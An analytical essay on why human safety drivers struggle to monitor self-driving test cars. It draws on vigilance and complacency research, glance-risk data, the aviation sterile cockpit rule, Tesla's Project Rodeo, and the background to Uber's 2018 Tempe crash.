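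People are poorly suited to both monitoring an automatic system and taking over from it. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for long when very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. It also requires an understanding of what the process is doing at that moment, which someone who has been watching rather than controlling it by hand has to build up, probably in a hurry. Monitoring is even harder if designers chose the automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, who is then supposed to judge whether those decisions are good enough.

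Bainbridge questioned the use of an alarm to monitor an automated system, asking who would notice when the alarm failed. The objection is even stronger for a test vehicle. If a developer had a device that reliably detected pedestrians the system had missed, it would build the device into the system. The safety driver is there to catch the errors that remain after that.

Bainbridge's argument applies less well to safety drivers in two respects. A plant operator is a permanent part of the design, whereas a safety driver is there for a period of testing, partly to find faults. Safety drivers can also keep up their driving skills by driving manually for part of the day. Her point that watching is difficult applies to them most fully, and psychologists have since tested it in cars.

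### The decrement in a self-driving car

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, watching the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes an experiment the same team then ran to find out whether the cause was underload or overload. Sixty people, most of them about 20 years old, sat in a simulated car travelling at 60 mph along a straight, foggy road. About one in 19 of the vehicles waiting at junctions stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one that did. The experiment varied between participants whether they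 passed a vehicle every two seconds or every four, and whether the vehicles appeared on alternate sides of the road or on either side at random.

People detected more of the dangerous vehicles when there were fewer vehicles to inspect and when they knew which side to look at, which favours the overload account. By the end of the drive, the ability to react to hazards had fallen by as much as 21%, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). Detection was significantly better in the first ten minutes than in any later period and did not change significantly after that, so the decline came even earlier than in Mackworth's test.

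Participants also pressed the button less often for vehicles that had stopped safely, so part of the decline may be due to people needing to be surer before they pressed. This would still be a problem in a real test car, because a driver who waits to be surer uses up the same 1.7 seconds as one who is slow to notice the hazard.

Greenlee slightly overstated the result in telling Rice University that the research "clearly shows" that drivers are not staying alert as they need to. Each vehicle was visible for only a third of a second, and participants had to judge a gap of 38 centimetres in fog. A dangerous vehicle appeared every 37 or 75 seconds on average, while a safety driver may wait days for a dangerous error. The experiment shows that people's attention declines within minutes when they have to inspect something closely and continuously. It is weaker evidence about attention on a quiet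 road with little to inspect.

On a quiet road, the more likely problem is drowsiness. For *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021), researchers at Ford's driving simulator needed 20 tired drivers to study the signs of fatigue. They brought people in during the afternoon and relied on the monotony of automated driving to tire them, rather than keeping them awake the night before. Earlier studies had led them to expect fatigue in as little as 15 minutes if drivers had no other task. They also excluded people who had consumed caffeine, though safety drivers are free to have it. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), a test-track study that recorded brain activity, also reported more pronounced fatigue and mental underload in Level 3 driving. However, a Level 3 user doesn't have to watch the road, so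 the comparison with a safety driver is loose.

Safety drivers may face overload on some roads and underload on others. A city route gives the driver more to inspect than anyone can keep up with for long, and an empty motorway gives them so little that they start to fall asleep. If a company tests on both, a remedy for one problem could make the other worse.

### Seeing the hazard and still hitting it

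Participants in Volvo's first experiment had only brief instructions, and nothing in the car reminded them to look at the road. In two further experiments, Victor and colleagues gave fuller instructions and added reminders to see whether people who kept watching would intervene.

In the second experiment, 16 new participants read in a two-page manual that the car had limitations and that they must supervise it continuously. A dashboard warning appeared if they looked away for too long. The warnings worked, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. After 15 minutes, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did nothing. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and five people hit the bag. All five had been looking ahead for all of the last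 five seconds.

The 60 participants in the third experiment had much more thorough preparation, including half an hour of classroom training, usually some days before the drive. The training covered objects that the car could not detect and included videos of risky situations in which the driver had to steer or brake. Half of the participants also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. The obstacle was either the bag or an inflatable car. Sixteen people hit it, nine who received the reminders and seven who did not, a difference too small to be meaningful.

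Across the two experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed. Most said afterwards that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. One said they had almost steered around the bag but held back because they believed the car would do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and those who avoided the obstacle at 3.8. When Victor and colleagues asked the trusting drivers for their reasons, some mentioned how steadily the car had kept its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. A smooth ride is good evidence that a car can follow a lane and hardly any evidence that it can recognise a rubbish bag, but people seem to treat it as evidence of general competence.

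The trust ratings should be treated with caution because participants gave them after the event, when someone who had just hit a bag might look for an explanation. Trust was also not the only problem. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not. Several others said they hadn't noticed the obstacle until the vehicle in front swerved, although they had been looking towards it when it came into view on a bend, about 14 seconds before their car reached it.

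The setting probably raised the number of crashes too. A backup safety driver was in the car, and some participants said that in a controlled test the collision probably wouldn't have been dangerous. In traffic, more of them might have braked just in case. Whatever the exact figure, the experiment shows that people can have their eyes on the road, their hands on the wheel and recent training in the car's limits, and still wait for the car to act.

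*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), another simulator study, found a similar delay. Drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car was driving than when they were. In manual driving, most acted in advance of the hazard. The study found only one isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a pedestrian, which the researchers thought might be due to chance. Drivers may therefore have seen the hazards about as early in both conditions but acted later when the car was driving. Where drivers look still matters, and *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* sums up earlier evidence that hands-off drivers look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at places where danger may appear.

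### Google's early trials

Google came across the problem on real roads. In autumn 2012, it began lending cars that could drive themselves on motorways to employees who did not work on the project. According to Google's October 2015 monthly report on the project, they promised to pay attention all the time and knew that a camera was filming them, but one turned round at 65 mph to look for a phone charger on the back seat. In 2017 John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, which had grown out of the project, told reporters that the recordings also showed people putting on make-up and napping.

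Google responded by abandoning cars that need their owner's supervision and concentrating on one that needs none. The story therefore also explains the company's commercial strategy, and the company published no figures on how many employees misbehaved or how soon. But it does answer one objection to the laboratory work, because these employees were in real traffic and risked their own lives if the car made a mistake. Their promise, the camera and the danger together did not keep all of them watching.

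### Are professionals different?

None of the people in these driving experiments was a professional safety driver. Victor and colleagues excluded test drivers and anyone who worked on driving automation. A developer could fairly say that the results show why it selects, trains and pays people for the job instead of putting ordinary motorists in prototypes.

Selection can be demanding. The 26 Chinese safety drivers in the study by Chu and colleagues had worked in driving jobs for an average of 6.8 years. Their training lasted from a few weeks to several months, and one reported that about half of his group had failed the exams. They also had strong reasons to pay attention. Their companies treated accident rates as the most important measure of performance, and eight drivers said that an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal.

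The drivers describe the work very differently from what the simulator studies would suggest. Twenty-four of the 26 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it. Few had noticed their attention falling over time, and one felt that his focus improved the longer he drove. Chu and colleagues offer several explanations. The drivers usually worked for no more than an hour before a break, and they were on busy city streets with an unpredictable car. The interviewers also could not rule out that drivers were reluctant to admit neglecting their duty.

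A later survey is less reassuring. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, questioned 32 test operators of driverless taxis in Wuhan, and 14 of them (43.8%) felt bored and tired after an hour. This is compatible with the earlier study, whose drivers worked stints of roughly an hour, because someone can concentrate hard for an hour and then be in poor condition to begin another. One driver in the earlier study also said that the work left him very tired by the end of the day.

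Both studies rely on drivers' own reports, which are a weak measure of vigilance because people who miss something usually don't know they missed it. Finding the work demanding also doesn't show that the drivers did it well, since participants in the experiments by Greenlee and colleagues found the watching demanding while their performance fell. A better test would compare how many errors professional drivers catch in the first and last 15 minutes of a stint, with a known number to find in each. The Californian reaction times come closest to an objective measure of professionals. They rose slightly as the cars covered more miles, but they include only failures that the car announced.

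Research from other occupations gives some reason to doubt that professionals are immune to lapses in attention. Mackworth tested servicemen because the armed forces needed to know how their operators would perform. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on complacency and concludes that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Pilots and radar operators do a different job from safety drivers, but they too are selected, trained and paid to watch.

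Training probably helps with some lapses more than others. It can do a lot to stop drivers looking away, because they can learn a routine for scanning the road and companies can enforce rules about phones. It can also teach drivers to recognise when they are getting tired, though this is much less useful if the schedule doesn't let them stop. AVSC recommends training in techniques for staying alert and for recognising degraded attention.

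Excessive trust is harder to reduce through training. The classroom course at Volvo told drivers about the type of failure they later met, but more than a quarter of them still crashed. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have influenced them more than the half-hour course. Experiencing one failure did not solve the problem either. In the second experiment, five of the 16 drivers hit the bag only 15 minutes after the car had drifted out of its lane. People may not apply what they learn from one type of error to another.

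Repeated and varied failures may be better at keeping drivers attentive. In the flight simulator, people went on checking a system whose reliability kept changing, and safety drivers have far more experience of a car's mistakes than Volvo's employees did. This is a good argument for repeated fault-injection training on a closed course. The same evidence suggests that safety drivers are probably least complacent early in a test programme, when the car still makes plenty of errors. Chu and colleagues found that companies paid less attention to their drivers' understanding of the car after the novice period, which is about when complacency would begin to matter.

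The objection is partly right. A trained driver who expects errors should do better than the participants in the experiments, so the results give no reason to expect that 28% of safety drivers would hit a rubbish bag, or that their ability to react would fall by a fifth within 40 minutes. But evidence from other professions suggests that training and motivation only reduce such lapses and don't eliminate them.

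### Why a better system is harder to watch

If a test car averages 25 mph and makes a dangerous error once every 100 miles, its safety driver has to intervene about every four hours and will probably distrust the car. If the developer then improves the software until such an error occurs once every 10,000 miles, the driver waits 400 hours between errors. At five hours of supervised driving a day, that is 80 working days, or nearly four months.

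Watching gets harder over those four months because the signal is rarer, the driver has less practice at intervening, and every uneventful day is another reason to trust the car. Parasuraman and colleagues tested two levels of reliability, both too low to show this effect, but in later laboratory studies at more realistic levels, people monitored much worse. AVSC acknowledges that test drivers must stay vigilant for longer as errors become rarer, and that repeated success does not reduce the need for vigilance.

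The driver's suspicions are also correct less often as the car improves. In the earlier invented example, a driver who acted at the first suspicion prevented 95 collisions and took over unnecessarily 2,000 times, so about one suspicion in 22 was correct. If the system becomes ten times more reliable and the driver remains equally suspicious, the driver still takes over unnecessarily about 2,000 times but prevents only nine or ten collisions. About one suspicion in 210 is correct.

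It would still be right to act on each suspicion, since one in 210 is well above the earlier threshold of about one in a thousand. But for every takeover that was needed, the driver makes about two hundred others and learns from the engineers that the car would have coped. Few people would go on reacting just as quickly, particularly at a company that wants fewer takeovers.

Some of this growing trust is reasonable, because the car has improved. The roads may well be safer overall even if the driver catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. But drivers cannot match their attention to the true error rate, because nobody knows it and a software update may change it overnight. If an update introduces a new fault, the car is unreliable again, but the driver has spent months getting used to watching a reliable one.

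Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the most investment in training that person. Test drivers therefore need more practice with failures late in development than at the beginning, because by then the car fails too rarely to give them that practice. A company will probably be tempted to give them less, since its drivers are experienced by that stage and its cars seldom go wrong.

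## Other duties: what counts as one and why it interferes

In the flight simulator experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people became complacent only when they had other work to do. Companies often give safety drivers other work. According to Chu and colleagues, some Chinese drivers went out alone and others with engineers, and their companies might also expect them to record data, help with debugging and maintain the hardware. One driver said that the engineer in the car was too busy to do everything, so he had taught the driver some code for adjusting the program and how to query the database. Whether this work interfered with supervision depends on whether the car was moving while the driver did it.

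### What each duty takes from the driver

Another duty can compete with supervision for the driver's eyes, hands or thought. It can also make the driver less willing to intervene.

| Duty | What it takes | When it tends to come up |
|---|---|---|
| Logging an event on a tablet | Eyes, hands and thought | Just after the car has done something unusual |
| Reading diagnostics | Eyes and thought | When the system seems to be behaving oddly |
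| Radio contact with a control room | Thought, and a hand if there is a button to hold | When the control room calls, or after an incident |
| Training a colleague | Thought, and sometimes eyes | When something on the road needs explaining |
| Serving passengers | Eyes and thought, and sometimes hands | At stops, and after sudden braking |
| Gathering data on how the system handles trouble | Willingness to intervene | While the system is making an error |

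A duty that takes the driver's eyes off the road is the easiest to recognise as a problem. A duty that occupies a hand matters most when the car suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver has to be steering back within about 0.6 seconds. A duty that occupies the driver's mind is harder to spot, because the driver may still be facing the road.

Most of these duties come up when the driver is most likely to have to intervene. A new colleague riding along asks questions when the car does something strange, and passengers want to know why it has just braked. A company that judges a duty only by how many minutes it takes will overlook this timing.

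### Where supervision ends

Some tasks that look like extra work are part of supervising the car. AVSC wants drivers to learn to recognise whether the automated system is engaged, to avoid confusion over who is driving. If a driver wrongly believes the system is on, nobody is driving. Glancing at the indicator is therefore part of the job, as are checking the mirrors, noticing that it has started to rain and knowing which way the car is about to turn.

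A useful test is whether the information could change what the driver does with the controls in the next few seconds. Checking that the system is engaged passes this test, but describing its last error on a tablet does not, because that error is over. Among diagnostics, a warning light for a failed sensor may be a reason to take over now, but a graph of the computer's workload over the past hour can wait.

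A task can be safety-related and still count as another duty. Logging is safety-related because engineers use the logs to find and correct faults, which may protect many people later, but it does not protect a pedestrian who is crossing the road while the driver is typing.

Under AVSC's cabin rules, the driver may not use a personal electronic device, eat, smoke or wear headphones while the vehicle is moving, and conversation should keep to topics related to safe operation. The co-driver may use the equipment needed to monitor and operate the technology. AVSC leaves fault logging to the briefing after the trip, when the crew also makes sure every unplanned intervention is recorded.

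AVSC does let the crew discuss during the trip which events should go into the notes, so a driver may say "note that late braking" to a co-driver. This still counts as another duty by the test above, but it takes about a second and the driver can keep their eyes on the road.

### The argument for a single duty

The case against giving the driver other duties rests on four premises:

- Dangerous errors can come without warning.
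- The driver has little time to correct them.
- Another task takes the driver's attention away at moments the driver cannot choose safely.
- Often nothing else will catch the error.

If all four are true, another task will sometimes turn an error that the driver would have corrected into a collision.

Some errors come with a warning, and drivers learn where to expect others. If a company used this knowledge to allow other tasks only on roads where the system has done well, drivers would be doing those tasks where they least expect trouble, and a software update could still introduce a new fault there. The argument against other tasks holds as long as some dangerous errors come without warning, as some clearly do.

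The time available is short in nearly all traffic. The 1.7 seconds in the van example would shrink to about 0.4 seconds at 10 mph. The premise fails when the car is parked or on a closed track with nobody to hit, so other duties are much easier to justify then.

Sometimes another safeguard catches the automated system's error. The vehicle may have its own automatic emergency braking, which AVSC expects drivers to be familiar with. A co-driver may shout a warning, but that helps only if the driver then acts. A pedestrian may jump back, but no company should rely on that. Independent emergency braking would weaken the case for giving the driver only one duty, but only for obstacles it can detect, at speeds where it works, and if the developer has left it on. It does little about a car that drifts into the next lane or runs a red light. A developer who wants to rely on it should first measure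 how many of the system's errors it would have caught.

The remaining premise, about attention, is the one a developer is most likely to dispute, because each interruption can be so short.

### Three seconds, twenty times an hour

Suppose a driver makes 20 log entries an hour and each takes three seconds. That is one minute an hour, or 1.7% of the time, which a manager might reasonably consider little time to give up for good data. If dangerous errors came at random times, only one in 60 would happen during an entry.

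But the driver makes an entry because something unusual has happened. If the car has just braked oddly for a traffic cone, there are probably more cones ahead. Suppose that a dangerous error is ten times as likely in the ten seconds after an unusual event as at other times, and that the driver always makes the entry within those ten seconds. Then one dangerous error in nine will happen during an entry.

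Suppose *f* is the share of time spent on entries, *w* is the share of time that falls within ten seconds of an unusual event, and *k* is how many times more likely errors are in that period. The share of errors that happen during an entry is then *fk*/(1 + *w*(*k* − 1)). Here *f* is 1/60, *w* is 1/18 and *k* is 10. If *k* were 5 instead, the share would be about one in 15. These values are invented, but a company could estimate *k* from its own records by counting how many interventions come shortly after another unusual event.

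A single driver would probably never notice the problem, so logging would seem harmless. In the earlier example of a car that makes one dangerous error every 400 hours, an error would happen during a log entry once in 3,600 hours of supervision, or nearly three years of working days. A company with 100 such cars, each running five hours a day, would have an error during a log entry about once a week.

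The driver could reduce the risk by waiting for a quieter moment to make an entry. If every entry came outside the ten-second periods, only one error in 90 would happen during an entry. This is a large improvement, and a company that insists on logging while the car is moving should at least tell its drivers to wait. But the driver then has to remember the details, which also takes some attention, and has to recognise a quiet moment correctly.

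Fortune (2025) describes a public tracker of faults in Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Volunteers log problems on the car's built-in screen during the trip, and the top contributors receive weekly recognition. These volunteers are ordinary owners using driver assistance, not safety drivers, but the recognition gives them a reason to make an entry immediately after something has gone wrong.

### Glances away from the road

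The best-known evidence on short interruptions comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which researchers recorded people's everyday driving for 18 months. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) added up the time that drivers' eyes were off the road ahead during six seconds around the start of each crash or near-crash, such as when the vehicle ahead began to brake. They compared these totals with those from 5,000 six-second samples of ordinary driving.

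They express the result as an odds ratio, which for rare events is roughly the number of times by which the risk increases. A value of 1 means no difference from ordinary driving. These are their figures when they leave out glances at mirrors and checks for traffic through the side windows:

| Total time with eyes off the road, in six seconds | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
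| Up to 0.5 s | 1.13 | 0.67–1.92 |
| 0.5–1.0 s | 1.12 | 0.79–1.59 |
| 1.0–1.5 s | 1.14 | 0.79–1.65 |
| 1.5–2.0 s | 1.41 | 0.98–2.04 |
| More than 2.0 s | 2.27 | 1.79–2.86 |

Only the increase for more than two seconds is statistically significant. The durations are totals, so a driver who splits a three-second log entry into three one-second glances still falls in the bottom row. The other rows don't show that shorter glances are safe. The interval for 1.5 to 2 seconds, for example, is compatible with both no increase in risk and a doubling.

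The purpose of a glance also mattered. Looking away from the road ahead for driving-related reasons, such as checking a mirror, had an odds ratio of 0.45, probably because drivers who check their mirrors are alert. This supports treating mirror checks as part of supervision. Tasks that made complex demands on the eyes or hands roughly tripled the risk, and moderately demanding ones doubled it.

A later analysis of the same recordings, *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* (Klauer, Guo and colleagues, 2010), found a smaller increase. It compared drivers with themselves at other times, so that differences between careful and careless people matter less. The odds ratio was 2.3 for tasks that needed more than two glances or button presses, and 1.4 for tasks that needed one or two, which was still a significant increase. A log entry with a menu and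 a text box would belong in the more demanding group.

Limiting every glance away from the road to less than two seconds probably does not solve most of the problem. In the National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014), which covers rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a newer collection of recordings, most of the crashes followed glances shorter than two seconds. A long glance is riskier than a short one, but short glances are so much more common that they precede more of the crashes.

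Most of the drivers who crashed had looked away when the road seemed safe, not while they were closing on the vehicle ahead. That vehicle slowed just afterwards, and they looked back too late. Virginia Tech (2006) had similarly concluded from the 100-car study that drivers often cannot predict when it is safe to look away, because the situation can change abruptly. The crashes are good evidence for the premise about attention, since the drivers could choose when to look away and still sometimes chose badly.

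These odds ratios cannot simply be transferred to test cars, because they come from cars that nobody was driving while the driver looked away. A test car goes on driving itself and will usually brake for the vehicle ahead, so a safety driver's glance away does harm only if the system makes an error at about the same time. The odds ratios are still relevant because they show how quickly a driver who is looking elsewhere loses the ability to respond, and the safety driver is in the car to respond when the system fails.

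Ordinary drivers can prepare to look away from the road more easily than safety drivers can. In *Drivers’ Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios* (2021), participants could block their own view of the road for one or two seconds. They did so more when traffic was undemanding. In the six seconds before the longer blackouts, they also looked more at the road ahead and at the speedometer. Ordinary drivers can also slow down or leave a bigger gap before looking away. A safety driver cannot do either without intervening, and has little time to prepare when an unusual event prompts an entry.

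### Talking

The evidence against talking is much weaker. In the 100-car study, the odds ratio was 2.8 for dialling a hand-held phone and 1.3 for talking or listening on one, and the latter was not significantly different from 1. In the later analysis, lengthy tasks that took the eyes off the road less, such as talking with passengers, were associated with significantly lower risk than ordinary driving.

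The National Academies' figures link talking to an even lower risk. The odds ratio for talking or listening on a mobile phone was 0.1, a tenth of the usual risk, and none of the drivers who crashed was in a phone conversation at the time. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.7, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The analysis also covers only rear-end collisions. According to the analysis, conversation might still make people miss a red light or cope worse with an unfamiliar situation.

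*Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* reports that people doing a demanding mental task looked more at the road ahead and less at their mirrors and dashboard. This might help someone following another car, but a safety driver has to notice much more than the brake lights in front. A safety driver who has not checked the mirrors doesn't know whether it is safe to steer round an obstacle.

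AVSC's limit on conversation is therefore less well supported by evidence than its ban on personal devices. It is still sensible, since a company loses little by asking its crew to save other topics for a break. Radio contact is harder to postpone because the caller cannot see the road. The driver should be free to ignore a call, and the control room should not fault the driver for not answering.

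### The sterile cockpit rule

Airlines faced the same problem earlier. In September 1974, Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 crashed short of the runway in fog at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing more than 70 people. The cockpit voice recorder had recorded the crew talking about politics and used cars during the approach. Investigators concluded that the pilots had lost track of their altitude and blamed poor cockpit discipline.

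In 1981, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced what pilots call the "sterile cockpit" rule. During taxi, take-off and landing, and in all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise, the crew may perform only the duties needed to operate the aircraft safely. The rule also bans eating and non-essential conversation. It lists company tasks that have to wait, including payroll records, calls to order galley supplies and announcements about the view.

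The rule for pilots is similar to AVSC's in two ways. It treats useful work for the employer as a distraction, just like gossip. It also doesn't let the crew decide whether they can manage other tasks alongside their flight duties, even though pilots are highly trained and there are normally two of them.

The sterile cockpit rule applies to only part of a flight. Above 10,000 feet, the crew of an airliner in cruise usually has minutes to deal with a problem and can do its paperwork then. A safety driver has no comparable period until the car is parked, because even on an empty motorway the car may be only seconds from a stopped vehicle or a drift out of its lane. The reasoning behind the rule therefore supports a stricter one for safety drivers than for airline crews. This is an argument by analogy, and the aviation rule is not evidence of how many collisions a similar rule for cars would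 prevent.

### Objections

A developer can reduce logging to one press of a button on the steering wheel. The driver doesn't need to look at anything, the car's recorder stores what happened before and after the press, and an engineer can add the description later. This takes the driver at most half a second of thought and gives the developer a record of events that the driver might forget by the end of the trip.

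This objection is largely right. The 1.4 odds ratio for tasks with one or two glances or presses comes mainly from everyday tasks, and a button that the driver can find by touch is probably less risky than most of them. Pressing it also takes less attention than trying to remember the event for an hour. A sensible rule would let the driver press the button after the danger has passed and describe the event after parking. For interventions, even the button may be unnecessary, since the cars described by Chu and colleagues recorded takeovers automatically.

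Spoken entries can still distract the driver. *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* found that people who gave voice commands to their car's information system looked less at the road and mirrors and more at the dashboard displays. People who speak to a machine are tempted to check whether it has registered the command correctly. A sound recorder with no screen would avoid this, but the driver would still have to describe the event while the car went on to the next one.

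The developer also has to avoid adding options to the button. An engineer will want to know whether the event involved a pedestrian or a vehicle, and then how serious it was, and after a few such requests the driver will have to choose from a menu again.

Safety drivers may watch a reliable car for hours with nothing to do, and boredom can make them drowsy. Drowsiness is far more dangerous than a small task. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues found that driving while drowsy increased the risk of a crash or near-crash by four to six times, and in the 2010 analysis the odds ratio for drowsiness was 38.7. If a light task keeps the driver awake, banning it could cause more collisions than it prevents.

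In a rough calculation, whether a light task reduces risk by preventing drowsiness depends on which figures are used. Suppose the driver does the task all the time and it removes drowsiness completely. The 2006 report gives a doubling of risk for moderately demanding tasks and about a fivefold increase for drowsiness, so the task reduces risk only if the driver would otherwise be drowsy more than a quarter of the time. With the 2010 odds ratios of 1.4 for the task and 38.7 for drowsiness, the threshold is just over 1% of the time. People in the 100-car study were drowsy in about 4% of the samples of ordinary driving, so at that rate the task would reduce risk on the 2010 figures but increase it on the 2006 figures.

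The phone results support the boredom objection less than they seem to. Earlier studies had found that talking on the phone was associated with lower risk mainly among commercial drivers, especially long-haul truckers, and a common explanation was that it kept them awake. But drowsiness was rare in the National Academies' recordings, and the benefit still appeared. The analysis suggests instead that people talking on the phone are less likely to be doing something worse, such as texting, and that most of their glances away from the road ahead are for driving. A safety driver who already has no phone to text on would gain little from a conversation that keeps other drivers from texting.

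In the foggy simulator drive by Greenlee's team, however, people missed more hazards when they had more to inspect, so another task would probably add to the overload on a busy street. The flight simulator results support the same conclusion. None of these studies compared professional safety drivers on a quiet road with and without a light task, which is the experiment that would settle the matter.

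In the meantime, a company can use tasks that keep the driver's mind on the road. Advanced driving instructors have long asked learners to describe aloud the hazards they see and what they expect to happen next. A safety driver could do the same on quiet stretches and stay within AVSC's limit on conversation. Changing drivers more often also counters boredom, without adding a task.

Bus drivers answer questions, watch the doors and keep to a timetable. Police officers talk on the radio and look for suspects while driving, sometimes at high speed. Society relies on both, and it would seem strange to hold a safety driver to a stricter standard when the car does most of the driving.

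Bus drivers do much of their other work while the bus is stopped. Both bus drivers and police officers steer and brake themselves, so they can slow down when another task needs their attention. Safety drivers have handed this control to the system they are checking. A police officer's second task can also have an urgent benefit, such as catching someone dangerous, while a safety driver's log entry about late braking is just as useful an hour later. Police driving is still not a good model of safety, since some of the risk is unavoidable in police work.

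A co-driver may nearly double the cost of staffing a test car. A small company that has to pay for one may test less, find fewer faults or give up, and the public would then lose any safety benefit the system might have brought. AVSC itself recommends two-person crews only for early testing.

The expense of a second person doesn't in itself justify giving the driver both jobs. A company with one person in the car can record takeovers automatically, give the driver a button and hold a debriefing after the trip. It cannot have the driver pull over to write each note, because 20 two-minute stops would take up 40 minutes of every hour. If some work can't be automated and can't wait until after the trip, the test needs a second person.

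The company should also not decide on cost alone, because it gets the savings while other road users bear much of the added risk. The timing matters too. According to *I get and review Tesla FSD -- and give it an F*, Uber went from two safety drivers to one when its prototypes still needed an intervention about every 13 miles, a record most people thought was far too poor to justify the change.

### When the driver has a reason not to intervene

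A driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road can still have a conflicting duty. Some companies want drivers to take over less readily so that engineers get better data. The driver then has to choose between intervening and letting the test continue when there is least time to decide.

Drivers can also have their own reasons to wait. Chu and colleagues interviewed one driver who admitted that, on rare occasions when the road was empty, he had let the car keep behaving strangely because he was curious about what it would do.

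An instruction to wait can greatly raise the driver's threshold for taking over. In the earlier example, the threshold was a probability of failure of about one in a thousand. Suppose a supervisor complains about unneeded takeovers, and each one then seems 50 times worse to the driver. By the same formula, the driver now lets the car continue until its chance of failing is about one in 20, even though the danger to a cyclist in front of the car has not changed.

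Rules about blame can similarly discourage drivers from intervening. Some of the Chinese companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if the automated system had been driving without interference, so a driver who took over just before impact might share blame that would otherwise have been the company's. The drivers said they would intervene anyway, and one pointed out that he could also be blamed for failing to. But one would expect them to say this to an interviewer, and a company should not make its drivers choose between intervening and protecting themselves from blame.

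#### Project Rodeo

The most detailed public account of such a conflict concerns Tesla's Project Rodeo. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) reports that Business Insider interviewed nine current and former test drivers and three engineers about the programme. Its "critical intervention" team let the Full Self-Driving software handle the whole drive and took control only to prevent a collision. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver* adds that, according to the drivers and internal documents, the software stayed in control while cars ran red lights, swerved into other lanes and broke speed limits, and that supervisors encouraged drivers to avoid taking over.

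One former driver, John Bernal, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. Others said supervisors told them they had taken over too soon, even when the situation had made them uncomfortable, and that they felt they had to comply to keep their jobs. Another former tester described a drive with his trainer in which the car came within three feet of a cyclist before he braked. The cyclist jumped off his bike in fright, and the trainer called the late reaction "perfect".

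Three feet is about 0.9 metres. At 10 mph, a car braking hard at 7 m/s² needs 1.4 metres to stop, even if the driver's foot is already on the pedal. So the car must have been moving more slowly than that, or not heading straight for the cyclist, or the cyclist got out of its way. A test driver could not plan on any of these.

One engineer explained that they worked this way because, if drivers keep intervening too early, the team never reaches the exact moment at which it can understand the car's decision. Another compared such a driver to a parent who never lets go of a child's bicycle. A team that learns faster may also sooner remove a dangerous fault from software that thousands of customers already use. The critical intervention drivers were among the most experienced in the project, and none of the people interviewed had been in a crash involving the software.

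The lack of crashes among nine drivers is weak evidence that a practice that depends on braking at the last moment is safe. The need for data also doesn't explain why the cyclist had to be there. According to Electrek, Waymo has a team that does similar work, but in closed environments with dummies.

The account is limited as evidence. Braga and Electrek both rely on Business Insider's interviews, so they are not independent sources. Most of the people interviewed were anonymous, and some had left the company. Both Braga and Electrek openly disapprove of the programme, and neither reports a response from Tesla. Full Self-Driving was a driver-assistance system that needed constant supervision, so these drivers were not safety drivers in the strict sense. But they had the same task of watching unfinished software in traffic and correcting its errors, and the instruction to wait would affect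 a safety driver in the same way.

A co-driver can take over the logging but cannot relieve the driver of an instruction to delay a takeover for the sake of data. An engineer in the passenger seat who wants good data may make it harder to intervene. Driver monitoring doesn't help, because a driver who is waiting on purpose looks fully attentive. Only the company can remove the conflict, by telling drivers that data is never a reason to delay a takeover on a public road and by accepting the takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary.

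According to Axios, Argo AI had a policy of this kind in 2018, called "no heroes". Such a policy works only if supervisors follow it too. Engineers can still ask a driver after the trip what prompted a takeover, but a supervisor who complains that it came too soon teaches the driver to wait longer next time.

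## The Tempe crash of 2018

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried both a safety driver and a co-driver, whom Uber called an "event tagger". The co-driver checked the car's path and noted anything unusual, so the safety driver could leave logging to them. The fullest account of how this arrangement ended and what followed is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

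In September and October 2017, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which developed its self-driving cars, merged the two jobs. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that let a driver log an event with one or two touches, and it reasoned that one person could now do both. Uber described the change as an operational decision that let it run more test cars.

After the merger, the driver had to watch the road and the system, keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and log unusual events on the tablet. A driver who followed Uber's logging instructions closely would have been using the tablet at the riskiest moments. Uber told drivers to log each event as soon as possible, if conditions allowed. After a takeover, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds, and the driver was supposed to press one to record whether the situation had been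 hazardous.

The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* lists the co-driver's former tasks besides logging, including pointing out abnormal driving by the car, calling out road signs and talking to the base. The tablet made logging easier, but nobody replaced the co-driver as a second observer.

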